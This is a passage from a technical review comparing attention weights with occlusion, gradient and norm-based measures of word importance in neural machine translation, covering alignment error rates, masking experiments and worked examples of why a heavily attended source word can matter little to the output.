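Prediction difference outperforms attention in all five comparisons, by between 3 and 15 points. In the 2019 study, it did so even though the attention layer was chosen after the results were known. The lead looks much larger against the mean over layers, which the same study gives as 56.44 for Chinese-English and 74.59 for German-English. Those two means may not be comparable, because averaging the six layers' error rates reproduces the German-English figure but gives 66.90 for Chinese-English.

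Occlusion's lead over attention is also smaller than the differences between models. Garg and colleagues got an error rate of 32.6 per cent from the best attention layer of their own German-English Transformer, which is lower than the rate for either measure in either study. The table therefore doesn't establish that attention in general aligns words less well than occlusion, though within a given model the evidence fairly consistently favours occlusion.

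The statistical tool fast_align did better than both measures in the 2019 study, with alignment error rates of 36.57 per cent for Chinese-English and 26.58 per cent for German-English. Li and colleagues asked why a model that translates so well aligns words worse than an older tool, and suspected that the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced, was the cause. They calculated prediction differences for both source and prefix words, then sorted the target words by which of the two had the largest effect. About 70 per cent of target words depended more on the source.

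| Target words | Prediction difference, Chinese–English AER (%) | fast_align, Chinese–English AER (%) | Prediction difference, German–English AER (%) | fast_align, German–English AER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source matters more | 32.97 | 31.02 | 33.86 | 22.56 |
| Prefix matters more | 63.28 | 50.80 | 65.24 | 38.48 |

For Chinese-English words that depend mainly on the source, prediction difference aligns nearly as well as fast_align. Most of its disadvantage comes from words that depend more on the English prefix, such as the "a" in "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". The Chinese word for "navigator" affected "a" more than any other source word did, but the English "is" in the prefix affected it even more. Linking "a" to "navigator" is therefore a wrong alignment, and it also explains little about why the model predicted "a". The study does not split attention's errors in the same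 way, so it does not show whether attention fails only on these words or also on those that depend mainly on the source.

Some of the errors in these tables may come from the model rather than the method used to measure word importance. In forced decoding from Chinese to English, the model's top prediction differed from the reference word 49 per cent of the time when prediction difference linked that word to the wrong source word, and 35 per cent of the time when the link was right. The gap was wider for words that depended mainly on the source. These results would be expected if some wrong links occurred because the model relied on the wrong word.

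### The model's own translations

On 200 hand-aligned Chinese-English translations from Li and colleagues' own model, prediction difference had an alignment error rate of 20.44 per cent, compared with 25.23 per cent for fast_align.

Prediction difference had an error rate of 41.77 on human translations and 20.44 on the model's own, but the two figures are not comparable because they refer to different English sentences, for which people drew different links. Ding and colleagues noticed that models tend to translate more literally than people do, which makes the result easier to align by any method, and fast_align's error rate also fell. Only the ranking within each set is meaningful, and fast_align was ahead on human translations while prediction difference was ahead on the model's own. The reversal makes sense, because fast_align uses general statistics about which words correspond, while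 prediction difference depends on how the model arrived at each word. The test on 200 translations did not include attention, so occlusion's best result does not show how it compares with attention.

Ding and colleagues did test attention on the models' own translations, though with automatic alignments as the reference and with gradients in place of occlusion. Their importance score multiplies the gradient for a source word's embedding $e_j$ by the embedding itself. This is a close relative of prediction difference. If the probability changed in a straight line as the embedding shrank to zero, the two would be equal:

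$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{j \to \mathbf{0}}) \approx \frac{\partial P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{\partial e_j} \cdot e_j$$

Real models are far from linear, so Ding and colleagues also used a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the embeddings 30 times and averages the scores. They tested three types of German-English model, including a convolutional one, which builds each vector from a window of neighbouring words.

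| AER (%), German–English | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations: attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Human translations: gradient times embedding | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Human translations: the same, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| Own translations: attention | 27.4 | 33.6 | 50.2 |
| Own translations: gradient times embedding, smoothed | 13.7 | 20.5 | 26.6 |

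The smoothed gradients outperformed attention in every setting, by a larger relative margin on the models' own translations. The added noise alone does not explain this, because smoothing the attention weights in the same way made them worse in all three German-English models. Without smoothing, the gradient score is useless for the Transformer, so it cannot be used there to estimate occlusion with little compute.

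The Transformer column understates how well attention can align words, because the weights come from the final layer, and the second-to-last layer of a similar model aligned words far better. In the recurrent model, which does not have this problem, attention was about 11 points worse than the smoothed gradients on human translations and 13 points worse on the model's own translations.

Ding and colleagues also measured how widely each method spread its scores over the source words. The Transformer's attention weights were more concentrated than the convolutional model's (average entropy of 1.73 against 2.09, where lower means more concentrated), but they aligned words less accurately. A sharp heat map therefore doesn't guarantee that the weight is on the right words.

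Attention weights, like any unsigned measure, cannot show whether a source word made an output word more or less likely. In one published example, a German sentence contained "nur" ("only"), which had no counterpart in the English reference translation. An unsigned gradient score connected "nur" strongly with "should", but the signed score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" made "should" less likely. The signed score is clearly better for alignment.

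### Finding influential and untranslated words

Word alignments give little information about target words with no specific counterpart in the source sentence. In the 2020 study by Li and colleagues, between 4.7 and 9.2 per cent of target words had no human-annotated link to a source word. One example is "as a result of" in a sentence where the connection was only implicit in the Chinese. Tests based on the model's behaviour can cover these words too.

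He and colleagues tested whether a measure could find the source words that matter most for the whole translation. They masked the top-ranked words in each sentence, had the model translate again, and recorded how far the BLEU score fell. Their preferred measure was integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones. Masking five words chosen this way cut the Transformer's BLEU score for Chinese to English by 55 per cent. Masking words chosen by attention lowered the score less, with a difference of about one BLEU point or more. It still lowered the score clearly more than masking random words, and also more than masking random nouns, verbs and adjectives. Attention therefore contains information about which words matter, but less than the gradients do.

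He and colleagues also tested a form of occlusion they call erasure. They masked each source word separately, had the model translate the sentence again, and used the change in BLEU as the word's importance. Erasure beat integrated gradients when they masked only one word per sentence, which is unsurprising because erasure selects that word using almost the same test. Integrated gradients did better when they masked two or more words, probably because removing words one at a time misses the importance of words with overlapping information.

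In another experiment, He and colleagues tested how well attention and occlusion could detect untranslated words. Ten annotators compared 500 Chinese sentences with their machine translations and marked the source words that the model had failed to translate, finding 553 in 178 sentences. An untranslated word should have contributed little to the translation, so the researchers flagged the least important words by each measure and compared them with the annotators' marks. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged words that were untranslated with the share of untranslated words that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

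| F1 score | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% flagged | Lowest 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Erasure performs much better than attention, although neither would be much use to a translator. A low score does not always mean an error, because many function words contribute little to a good translation. The comparison is also a little unfair to attention, because erasure uses a human translation to calculate BLEU, and the other two methods do not have access to one. The attention weights also came from the Transformer's last layer, which is often a poor choice.

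### Predicting the model's choice from a few words

Li and colleagues (2020) proposed a different test. If a measure picks out the words that determined a prediction, another model should make the same prediction from those words alone. For each step of a translation, they kept only the highest-scoring source word and the highest-scoring word of the target prefix. They trained a small network to predict the translation model's top choice from these two words, then measured its perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 5 means that the network was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among five equally likely words, so lower is better.

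| Transformer | Attention | Prediction difference | Size of gradient | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, small corpus | 13.9 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 119.5 |
| Chinese–English, small corpus | 30.8 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 180.9 |
| French–English, small corpus | 12.1 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 155.4 |
| German–English, large corpus | 17.0 | 5.4 | 15.1 | 197.4 |
| Chinese–English, large corpus | 27.3 | 7.7 | 16.5 | 263.5 |
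| French–English, large corpus | 41.1 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 163.7 |

Prediction difference performs far better than the other methods in all six cases. The order of the four methods stayed the same when the researchers kept more than one word from each side and when they used the model's own translations as the prefix. The last column uses the gradient score of Ding and colleagues without smoothing, and confirms that it performs badly for Transformers.

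A new network learns regular patterns most easily, so the test might favor measures that repeatedly pick the same word pairs. Prediction difference produced fewer distinct combinations than attention on the small German-English corpus (1.62 million against 1.97 million). But the researchers also ran the test without a new network, by giving the translation model only the selected words. The perplexities were much worse because the model had never learned to translate from fragments, but prediction difference still had a lower perplexity than attention on that corpus (54.3 against 196.9).

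Part of the gap may come from the prefix rather than the source. One of the two selected words is a prefix word, chosen using either the Transformer's self-attention or occlusion of prefix words. If self-attention picked out poor prefix words, the perplexity would rise even if cross-attention and occlusion always agreed on the source word.

The comparison also favors occlusion in a subtler way, because occlusion measures prediction differences for the word that the model went on to choose, whereas the model computes its attention weights before choosing. Suppose a model is translating "heute kommt er", which could begin with "today" or "he", and gives "he" a probability of 0.51 and "today" 0.49. Occlusion for "he" will probably select "er", from which any network can guess "he". The attention weights have to support both options and may well put slightly more weight on "heute". The word that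 occlusion selects therefore reveals a choice that the model made by a narrow margin. This is reasonable for an explanation of "he", but the lower perplexity does not prove that attention misrepresents what the model used at that step.

### Teaching a student model

Attention did best in only one test, by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. They took importance maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and fed them into the attention mechanism of an untrained student model, on the assumption that better maps would help the student more. The student was trained on 220,000 sentence pairs with these maps and also received maps for the test sentences.

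The study compared eight kinds of map: cross-attention, value zeroing and six based on gradients. It did not include occlusion of source words. The closest method it tested was value zeroing, which removes a position's contribution inside an attention layer. The teachers were Marian-MT, a family of Transformers for single language pairs, and the larger multilingual model mBART. The table gives the student's BLEU scores when the maps were multiplied into the encoder's attention scores, which was the most effective way of adding them.

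| Teacher and direction | No map | Attention | Value zeroing | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT, German–English | 25.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 37.7 |
| Marian-MT, French–English | 27.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Marian-MT, Arabic–English | 40.7 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 57.5 |
| mBART, German–English | 26.1 | 39.0 | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| mBART, French–English | 27.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 42.9 |
| mBART, Arabic–English | 40.7 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 59.5 |

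These gains are very large, and random maps lowered the scores, so the content of the maps clearly matters. Attention and value zeroing also scored highest when the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones. That version is closer to a test of faithfulness, because maps score well for capturing what the teacher does, even when its translations are wrong.

But no student of this size could reach a BLEU score of 74 just by translating better. The researchers calculated each map using the correct translation, and the student received the map before it began translating. A map has one column per target word, so it can reveal the translation's length and the order in which it covers the source words. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank the methods.

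Even the ranking may be unreliable, because some maps probably reveal more about the translation than others. The attention maps are averages over all layers, and the early layers of a Transformer tend to attend to the source word that was just translated. Their weights therefore help to identify the previous target word, which the teacher already had as input. This would help the student a lot, but it wouldn't make the maps a good explanation of the teacher's predictions.

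The gains came when the researchers put the maps into the encoder's self-attention, which normally connects source words with each other. Most of the maps made translations worse in cross-attention, even though links between source and target words would seem to belong there. Attention maps from Marian-MT lowered the German-English score by 0.2 to 10.1 points, depending on how the researchers combined them with the student's own weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's translation drifts away from the one they made the map for, so the map's columns no longer match the words.

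The other limit is that maps that another Transformer could have produced may be easier for a Transformer to use. To check this, the researchers trained a small separate Transformer to reconstruct each kind of map from a sentence and its translation. Attention maps were the easiest to reconstruct, as expected, since a Transformer computes them anyway. Across the eight methods, the student's BLEU score correlated strongly (0.88 to 0.97) with how often the reconstruction had the same top three source words as the real map. With only eight methods, all applied to the same teachers, it is hard to tell whether the maps helped because they describe the teacher well or because their form is easy for the student's attention to use.

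Ease of reconstruction cannot fully explain these results, though. mBART's attention maps are especially easy to reconstruct because they put high weights on the last source token for nearly every target word. Yet adding these maps to the student's attention scores, instead of multiplying them in, lowered the German-English BLEU score from 26.1 to 25.0, while value zeroing raised it to 43.4.

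## Why a highly attended word can matter little to the output

In mBART, the last source token gets a high attention weight for nearly every target word, but it can hardly be the reason the model chooses all of them. A word's attention weight can differ from its effect on the output for several reasons, one of which appears even in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A model with one attention layer

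Suppose a model computes one set of attention weights $a_j$ for a target word and uses them to mix the value vectors $v_j$ into $c = \sum_j a_j v_j$. It then gives the target word the score $w \cdot c$, where $w$ is a fixed vector for that word. Suppose also that removing one source word doesn't change the others' value vectors. The score is a weighted average of the numbers $w \cdot v_j$, which measure how strongly each source vector supports the target word.

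Setting the value vector of word $j$ to zero takes its term out of the sum, so the score drops by $a_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$. Removing the word altogether also increases the other weights, which have to sum to one again. Each of them grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_j)$, and the score drops by

$$w \cdot c - \frac{w \cdot (c - a_j v_j)}{1 - a_j} = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\; w \cdot (v_j - c)$$

For three source words with invented values, the results are:

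| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a_j$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Support $w \cdot v_j$ | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Drop in score after removal | −0.60 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Drop in score after zeroing the value vector | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

With all three words, the score is 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.4. Removing the first word raises the weights of the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score rises to 2.0. If we rank words by how much the score drops without them, the first word, which has the most attention, therefore comes last when words are removed and second when they are zeroed. The second word comes first with both methods. If we rank by the absolute change in score instead, the first word still only reaches second place when words are removed.

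If $r_j$ is the average support from the other words, weighted by their renormalised attention, the drop from removing a word is $a_j\,(w \cdot v_j - r_j)$. Zeroing also multiplies the attention weight by the word's support, but without first subtracting the other words' average support.

If every source vector gives the same positive support, the zeroing scores are proportional to the attention weights. The removal scores are all zero, because dropping one of several equal numbers does not change their average. The most attended word gets the highest removal score if it also has the highest support and the supports are not all equal. The lower ranks can still differ from the attention ranking, because a larger weight can make the score more negative for a word with below-average support.

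Renormalisation also constrains the signs of the removal scores, because they always sum to zero when each is multiplied by $1 - a_j$. So if removing one word lowers the target word's score, removing another must raise it. A negative removal score may therefore mean only that a word supports the target word less than the others do.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a sentiment classifier of nearly this kind, with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. They compared its attention weights with LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with the unknown-word symbol and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. They proved that in long texts, the LIME score of a word is approximately proportional to

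$$a_j\,(w \cdot v_j) - a_{h}\,(w \cdot v_{h})$$

averaged over the heads, where $h$ stands for the unknown-word symbol at the same position. The first term is the effect of zeroing the value vector. If $w \cdot v_j$ is zero, the attention weight has no influence on the score, however large it is. The second term depends on the replacement, and a word gets a score near zero if the symbol contributes about as much as the word did. If the symbol's contribution is similar at all positions, it shifts every score by a similar amount. This leaves the signed ranking alone but can change which words have the largest absolute scores.

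The same paper derives the gradient for a word's embedding. For one head, with $q$ as the query and $W_v$ and $W_k$ as the matrices that turn embeddings into values and keys, it is

$$a_j\, W_v^\top w + \frac{a_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; \big(w \cdot (v_j - c)\big)\; W_k^\top q$$

The first part is the effect of changing the word's value vector. The second part is the effect of changing its key, and therefore its attention weight, and contains the same difference $v_j - c$ as the removal formula. Both parts are multiplied by $a_j$, which helps explain why gradients and attention weights correlate at all.

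In one example review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and all the gradient methods did not. LIME also gave "questionable" a negative score, whereas attention weights cannot be negative. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their formulas may not carry over to deeper networks, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer. A Transformer for translation is much deeper, so the formulas explain a mechanism but do not predict how much attention will differ from the other methods.

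Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, also separate the two factors by analysing an attention score and a polarity score for each word, which correspond roughly to $a_j$ and $w \cdot v_j$. A heat map of attention weights shows only $a_j$.

Even if zeroing the vector for "teacher" greatly lowers the score of "Lehrer", that does not explain why the model scored "Lehrer" higher than "Dozent". The vector may contribute equally to both scores, in which case zeroing it lowers both by the same amount.

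### Short vectors

A source vector gives little support if it is short or if it points in an unhelpful direction. Kobayashi and colleagues corrected for length with what they call norm-based analysis. They rewrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one vector per source position:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the encoder's vector for position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the matrix that the layer applies to the head's output. They used the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. A position with a weight of 0.6 and an $f(x_j)$ of length 0.5 then scores 0.3, half as much as a position with a weight of 0.3 and an $f(x_j)$ of length 2. They combined a layer's heads by adding the vectors before taking the length, so contributions in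 opposite directions cancel.

In BERT, the vectors that attention weights multiply vary in length. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22 per cent of the mean on average, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Long vectors did not generally go with large weights. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for BERT's separator symbol, which often gets a very large weight, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary words. Frequent words also tended to have short vectors, but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. A large weight on "the" may therefore contribute less than the same weight on a rare noun.

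In German-English translation, using lengths instead of weights lowered the alignment error rate at both steps. These figures are averages over five training runs:

| AER (%) | Attention weights | Lengths of weighted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Output step, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Output step, mean over layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Input step, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Input step, mean over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

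The 6.3-point gain in the first row is several times the standard deviation between training runs (1.7 for weights and 1.4 for lengths), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But much of the error remains, and some of it probably arises because lengths ignore the direction of the vectors. In the three-word example, the third word counts against the target word, but it would still rank first by length if its vector were long enough. The lengths are also the same whichever target word the model produces.

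A long vector also need not matter for the word being predicted. When Kobayashi and colleagues chose the layer with the longest weighted vectors, its error rate was 25.0 per cent at the input step but 83.0 per cent at the output step. The layer that adds the most to the decoder's vectors therefore related to the target word the model had already produced. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for future work.

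The rest of the layer can also change what attention contributes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested several measures on BERT, using sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of a missing word. Raw attention weights highlighted the cue word less than random scores did. Including vector lengths helped a good deal, but also including the next two steps, which add back the layer's input and rescale the result, made the cue word look almost unused. Value zeroing, which also accounts for the feed-forward network at the end of the layer, showed that BERT did use the cue. A measure that accounts for more of the layer can therefore be less accurate than a simpler one if it still leaves part of the layer out.

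### Weight on the end tokens

The most extreme short vectors are at the end of the source sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured value vectors in a German-English Transformer and found that those of the end-of-sentence symbol had almost zero length in every head, in all five training runs.

Their explanation starts from the decoder, where each layer adds the output of cross-attention to a vector that carries information about the target prefix. The attention weights must sum to one, so the layer cannot turn attention off when the source has little to contribute. It can get nearly the same result by putting most of the weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. The sum then consists almost entirely of information from the prefix.

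This would explain why most of the model's alignment errors at the output step involved end tokens, and why masking those tokens often revealed the right source word.

In the one-layer model, suppose the end symbol has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero, and one ordinary word has the remaining weight of 0.1 and a support of 3. The score is 0.3. Zeroing the end symbol's value vector leaves the score unchanged, but masking its position gives the ordinary word all the weight and raises the score to 3. Although the end symbol contributes no information, its weight reduces the source's contribution to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Whether the end symbol matters little therefore depends on whether the researcher zeroes its value vector or masks its position.

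Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention to end tokens shows that a prediction relies on the target prefix, so the apparent alignment errors are informative about the model. To test this, they added a little random noise to all the source embeddings at once, kept the prefix intact, and measured how much the target word's probability varied. They then repeated the test with noise in the prefix instead. In a sentence beginning "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", the prefix had a large influence on "gentlemen", and they used gradients to trace much of that influence to "ladies". Later in the sentence, "by" depended strongly on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". In all these cases, the attention weight on the end tokens was high.

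This is good evidence for a link between end tokens and the total influence of the source. It does not show how individual source words rank, because the researchers added noise to the whole source at once. The noise was also very small, with a standard deviation of one per cent of each embedding's length, so the test is closer to measuring a gradient than to removing a word. A more direct test would blank out the entire source for many target words and correlate the drop in probability with the attention on ordinary words.

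The evidence from the whole test set is less tidy than the example. This table gives the share of target words with more than half of their attention on end tokens:

| Word class | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and similar words | 49.1 |
| Particles | 33.9 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7 |
| Nouns | 24.0 |
| Adverbs | 17.3 |
| Verbs | 12.4 |
| Determiners | 9.4 |
| Numbers | 6.8 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5 |

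Prepositions and particles often follow from the words before them, so their high shares support the account. But determiners and auxiliaries, which are also function words, rank near the bottom, well below nouns. Ferrando and Costa-jussà suggest that such words depend less on context. Alternatively, the model may often need the source to determine the number or tense of an article or auxiliary, even when the prefix makes the word class obvious.

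### Words that follow from the prefix

Attention and occlusion can disagree when the prefix nearly determines a target word, even if no end token is involved. The attention weights must sum to one, so some source word will have the highest weight even if no source word matters to the prediction.

For example, suppose the log-odds of a target word are the sum of a contribution from the prefix and the score of 1.4 from the three-word example. If the prefix contributes nothing, the target word has a probability of 0.80, and removing the second source word lowers it by 0.13. If the prefix contributes 5, the probability is 0.998, and removing the same source word lowers it by less than 0.002. The attention weights and the drop in log-odds (0.69) are the same in both cases, so log-odds are useful for telling a strong prefix apart from a source word with no effect.

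Li and colleagues separated the two kinds of target word with prediction difference. A target word is source-driven if the largest drop comes from a source word, that is, if

$$\max_{j}\, R(y_i, x_j) - \max_{k<i}\, R_o(y_i, y_k) > \varepsilon$$

where $R_o$ is the prediction difference for a prefix word, and prefix-driven if the difference goes the other way by more than $\varepsilon$. Their main results, in which prediction difference aligned prefix-driven words far less well, use $\varepsilon = 0$, so that nearly every target word falls into one of the groups.

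If a word in the prefix had a larger effect on an output word than any source word did, an alignment error on that output word means little for either measure. Besides supplying grammar, the prefix can help the model interpret an ambiguous source word. In the sentence about the admiral Zheng He, the Chinese character for "He" usually means "and". The model correctly treated it as a name, partly because of "Zheng" in the prefix, according to prediction difference. An older statistical system translated the same character as "and".

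The definition compares only the strongest single word on each side. A target word that depends moderately on four source words could therefore count as prefix-driven, and so could one that gets the same information from either of two source words when the other is blanked out. Blanking out the whole source and then the whole prefix, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did with noise, would be a useful second criterion.

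Li and colleagues also trained a small aligner on the translation model's internal vectors, using fast_align links as training examples. On prefix-driven words, its Chinese-English alignment error rate was 49.73 per cent, well below the 63.28 per cent for prediction difference, though it was slightly worse on source-driven words (34.44 against 32.97). The vectors may therefore contain information about the corresponding source word that the model hardly uses for its prediction. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the aligner's advantage must come from fast_align. Still, it shows how attention could link a target word to the correct source word even when occluding that source word has almost no effect on the prediction.

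### Information in neighbouring vectors

In the one-layer model, removing a word leaves the other source vectors unchanged. But in a real encoder, each position's vector carries information about other words, so occluding a word also changes its neighbours' vectors.

A simple extension of the example shows what this can do. Suppose the encoder builds each position's vector from the three words in these proportions:

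| Vector at | Share of word 1 | Share of word 2 | Share of word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Position 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the attention weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, words 1, 2 and 3 make up 0.28, 0.58 and 0.14 of the final mixture. The decoder attends mostly to position 1 but gets most of its information from word 2. In this case the attention weights correctly describe the positions, but it is a mistake to read the weight on position 1 as the weight on word 1.

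Attention rollout makes the same kind of calculation by multiplying the self-attention matrices of successive layers. It assumes that attention and the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around the attention step, contribute equally. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that this assumption is unjustified. Rollout also ignores the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply at every layer.

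Attention in recurrent models is consistent with mixing, although the evidence allows another explanation. Ghader and Monz measured how much attention falls on source words that human annotators had linked to the target word. In their German-English model, these source words received 54 per cent of the attention overall, 68 per cent for nouns and 49 per cent for verbs. Of the remaining attention for verbs, 16 per cent went to adverbs (including negation), 14 per cent to punctuation, and 9 per cent each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns, and its accuracy on verbs correlated little with how closely attention followed the alignment.

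Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs the other words it attends to when translating a verb, which makes sense for subjects and auxiliaries but less so for punctuation. Their encoder processed the sentence in one direction only, so the vector for a comma or full stop can contain information about everything before it, possibly including the verb. Occlusion could distinguish these explanations. If attention to a comma retrieves information about the verb, removing the verb should have a large effect and removing the comma a small one. If the model uses information about the subject itself, removing the subject should change the form of the predicted verb.

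Another way to study mixing is to train a model without an encoder. In *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, the decoder attends directly to the source embeddings and their position vectors, so each source vector represents only one word. One might expect attention to follow word alignment much better, but the results were mixed:

| | BLEU with encoder | BLEU without | AER with encoder | AER without |
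|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 32.6 | 29.5 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Chinese–English | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Without an encoder, the attention weights were more spread out in every layer. The decoder presumably had to collect the context the encoder would have provided, and attention should not peak sharply on one word when the model gathers information from several. Removing the encoder therefore removes one reason for poor alignment but creates another. The study did not measure occlusion, so agreement between the two measures may have improved even where the alignment did not. Jain and Wallace's results with text classifiers suggest that it did, since attention agreed much better with word removal when the encoder processed each word separately.

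The most direct evidence comes from speech. Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with two kinds of occlusion, one applied to the sound and the other to the encoder's output vectors. For the second, they zeroed each vector with a probability of 0.7, repeated this 20,000 times, and recorded how far the model's predictions moved. If mixing in the encoder causes disagreement, attention should match the second kind better. These are the Pearson correlations for speech translation, with attention averaged over all heads and layers:

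| Direction | Model size (parameters) | Occlusion of the sound | Occlusion of encoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 474 million | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English–Italian | 878 million | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian–English | 474 million | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian–English | 878 million | 0.492 | 0.633 |

The correlation rises in every case, by 0.03 to 0.14. Mixing may not explain the whole increase, because the two procedures differ in other ways. The sound has a frequency dimension, which the researchers had to collapse before the comparison, and how they collapsed it changed the correlations noticeably. But even with encoder vectors, where mixing cannot interfere, the match is far from perfect.

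Papi and colleagues found correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 across all their models and tasks, and interpret them as attention capturing 52 to 75 per cent of the relevance. That is generous, since shared variation is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which gives 27 to 57 per cent. They also removed the stretches of sound that each method ranked highest and measured how much this damaged an English transcription model's output. Attention scored 41.2 and the occlusion map scored 52.9 at the same time resolution, where higher is better, so attention found many of the important moments but missed some that occlusion found.

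A decoder layer can also use information about a word that an earlier layer added. Suppose layer 3 attends to "teacher" and adds information about it to the decoder's vector. Layer 5 can then use that information without attending to "teacher" again. The word would have little weight in layer 5 but a large occlusion effect, which is a good reason to check all the layers before concluding that the decoder didn't attend to the word.

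### Weights that precede the choice of word

Ding and colleagues pointed out that the model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next target word, so the weights are the same for every candidate word.

The three-word example makes the problem concrete. Keep the attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and add a second candidate, B, to the original target word, A:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total score |
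|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Contribution to A | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Contribution to B | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Difference, A minus B | −1.8 | 0.75 | −0.1 | −1.15 |

The attention weights are the same for A and B, but they rank the source words correctly only for B. B is also about three times as probable as A. In forced decoding, the human translation might contain A, and the researcher would then record a disagreement between attention and occlusion. The two would have agreed if the researcher had used B instead.

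This is why disagreement in forced decoding does not always mean there is a fault in the attention weights. It is also a reason to report results separately for target words that match the model's top choice. Free decoding reduces the problem but does not remove it when the model's top candidates had similar probabilities.

A fairer comparison uses an occlusion score that does not depend on the chosen word either. Papi and colleagues measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after occlusion, which reflects changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Neither the timing problem nor encoder mixing affects their results for encoder vectors, so the remaining disagreement must have other sources, such as the length and direction of the value vectors, the way the decoder combines its layers, or the occlusion procedure.

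### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect the same target word. For example, an end token with a short vector often occurs with a strong prefix. Each cause suggests a different check, and most need only a few extra runs of the model.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The highest weight is on an end token, and no source word has much effect | The prefix nearly determines the word, and the end token's value vector is close to zero | Measure the length of that value vector, then blank out the whole source and see whether the prediction survives |
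| The highest weight is on an ordinary word, but no source word has much effect | The prefix nearly determines the word, or several source words back each other up | Occlude prefix words, then occlude source words in groups |
| A word has a high weight, and zeroing its value vectors has little effect | The vectors are short, or they support competing words equally | Compare the lengths of the weighted vectors, then measure the effect on the difference between the top two candidates |
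| Zeroing a word's value vectors lowers the score, but masking its position raises it | The other words support the target word more strongly, and masking increases their weights | Mask the position, then repeat with the other weights held at their original values |
| Removing an encoder vector has a large effect, but removing the word at that position does not | The vector carries information about other words | Occlude the neighbouring words and measure how much each one changes that vector |
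| A word has a low weight and a large occlusion effect | Its information reaches the decoder through another position or another layer | Compare the attention of all layers, and check which encoder vectors change when the word is missing |
| The measures disagree on the reference word but agree on the model's top choice | The model computed the weights before the choice of word | Repeat the comparison with the change in the whole probability distribution |

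## How to test attention by changing the weights

Occlusion changes the source sentence and lets the rest of the model respond, including its attention. Researchers can also intervene later. They run the encoder on the complete sentence, replace the attention weights at one step of the translation, and let the decoder finish its prediction. In the notation for the recurrent model, the decoder then receives

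$$c'_i = \sum_j \alpha'_{ij} h_j$$

instead of $c_i$. The source words and the encoder vectors $h_j$ stay as they were, and only the proportions of the mixture differ. The result shows whether the decoder depends on the weights, whereas occlusion shows whether the prediction depends on a word.

A prediction can depend on a source word without depending on the attention weights. In the three-word example from the previous section, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the words' support is 1, 3 and −1, and the score is 1.4. Equal weights lower the score to 1.0, and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 raise it to 1.6. But if all three vectors had a support of 1.4, no set of weights that sums to one would change the score. This could happen if the encoder had copied the decisive information from one word to every position. Deleting that word might still ruin the prediction.

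The two kinds of test overlap in one case. Setting a single weight to zero and rescaling the others is the same as masking that position in cross-attention, which occludes its encoder vector.

### Altering one step of a translation

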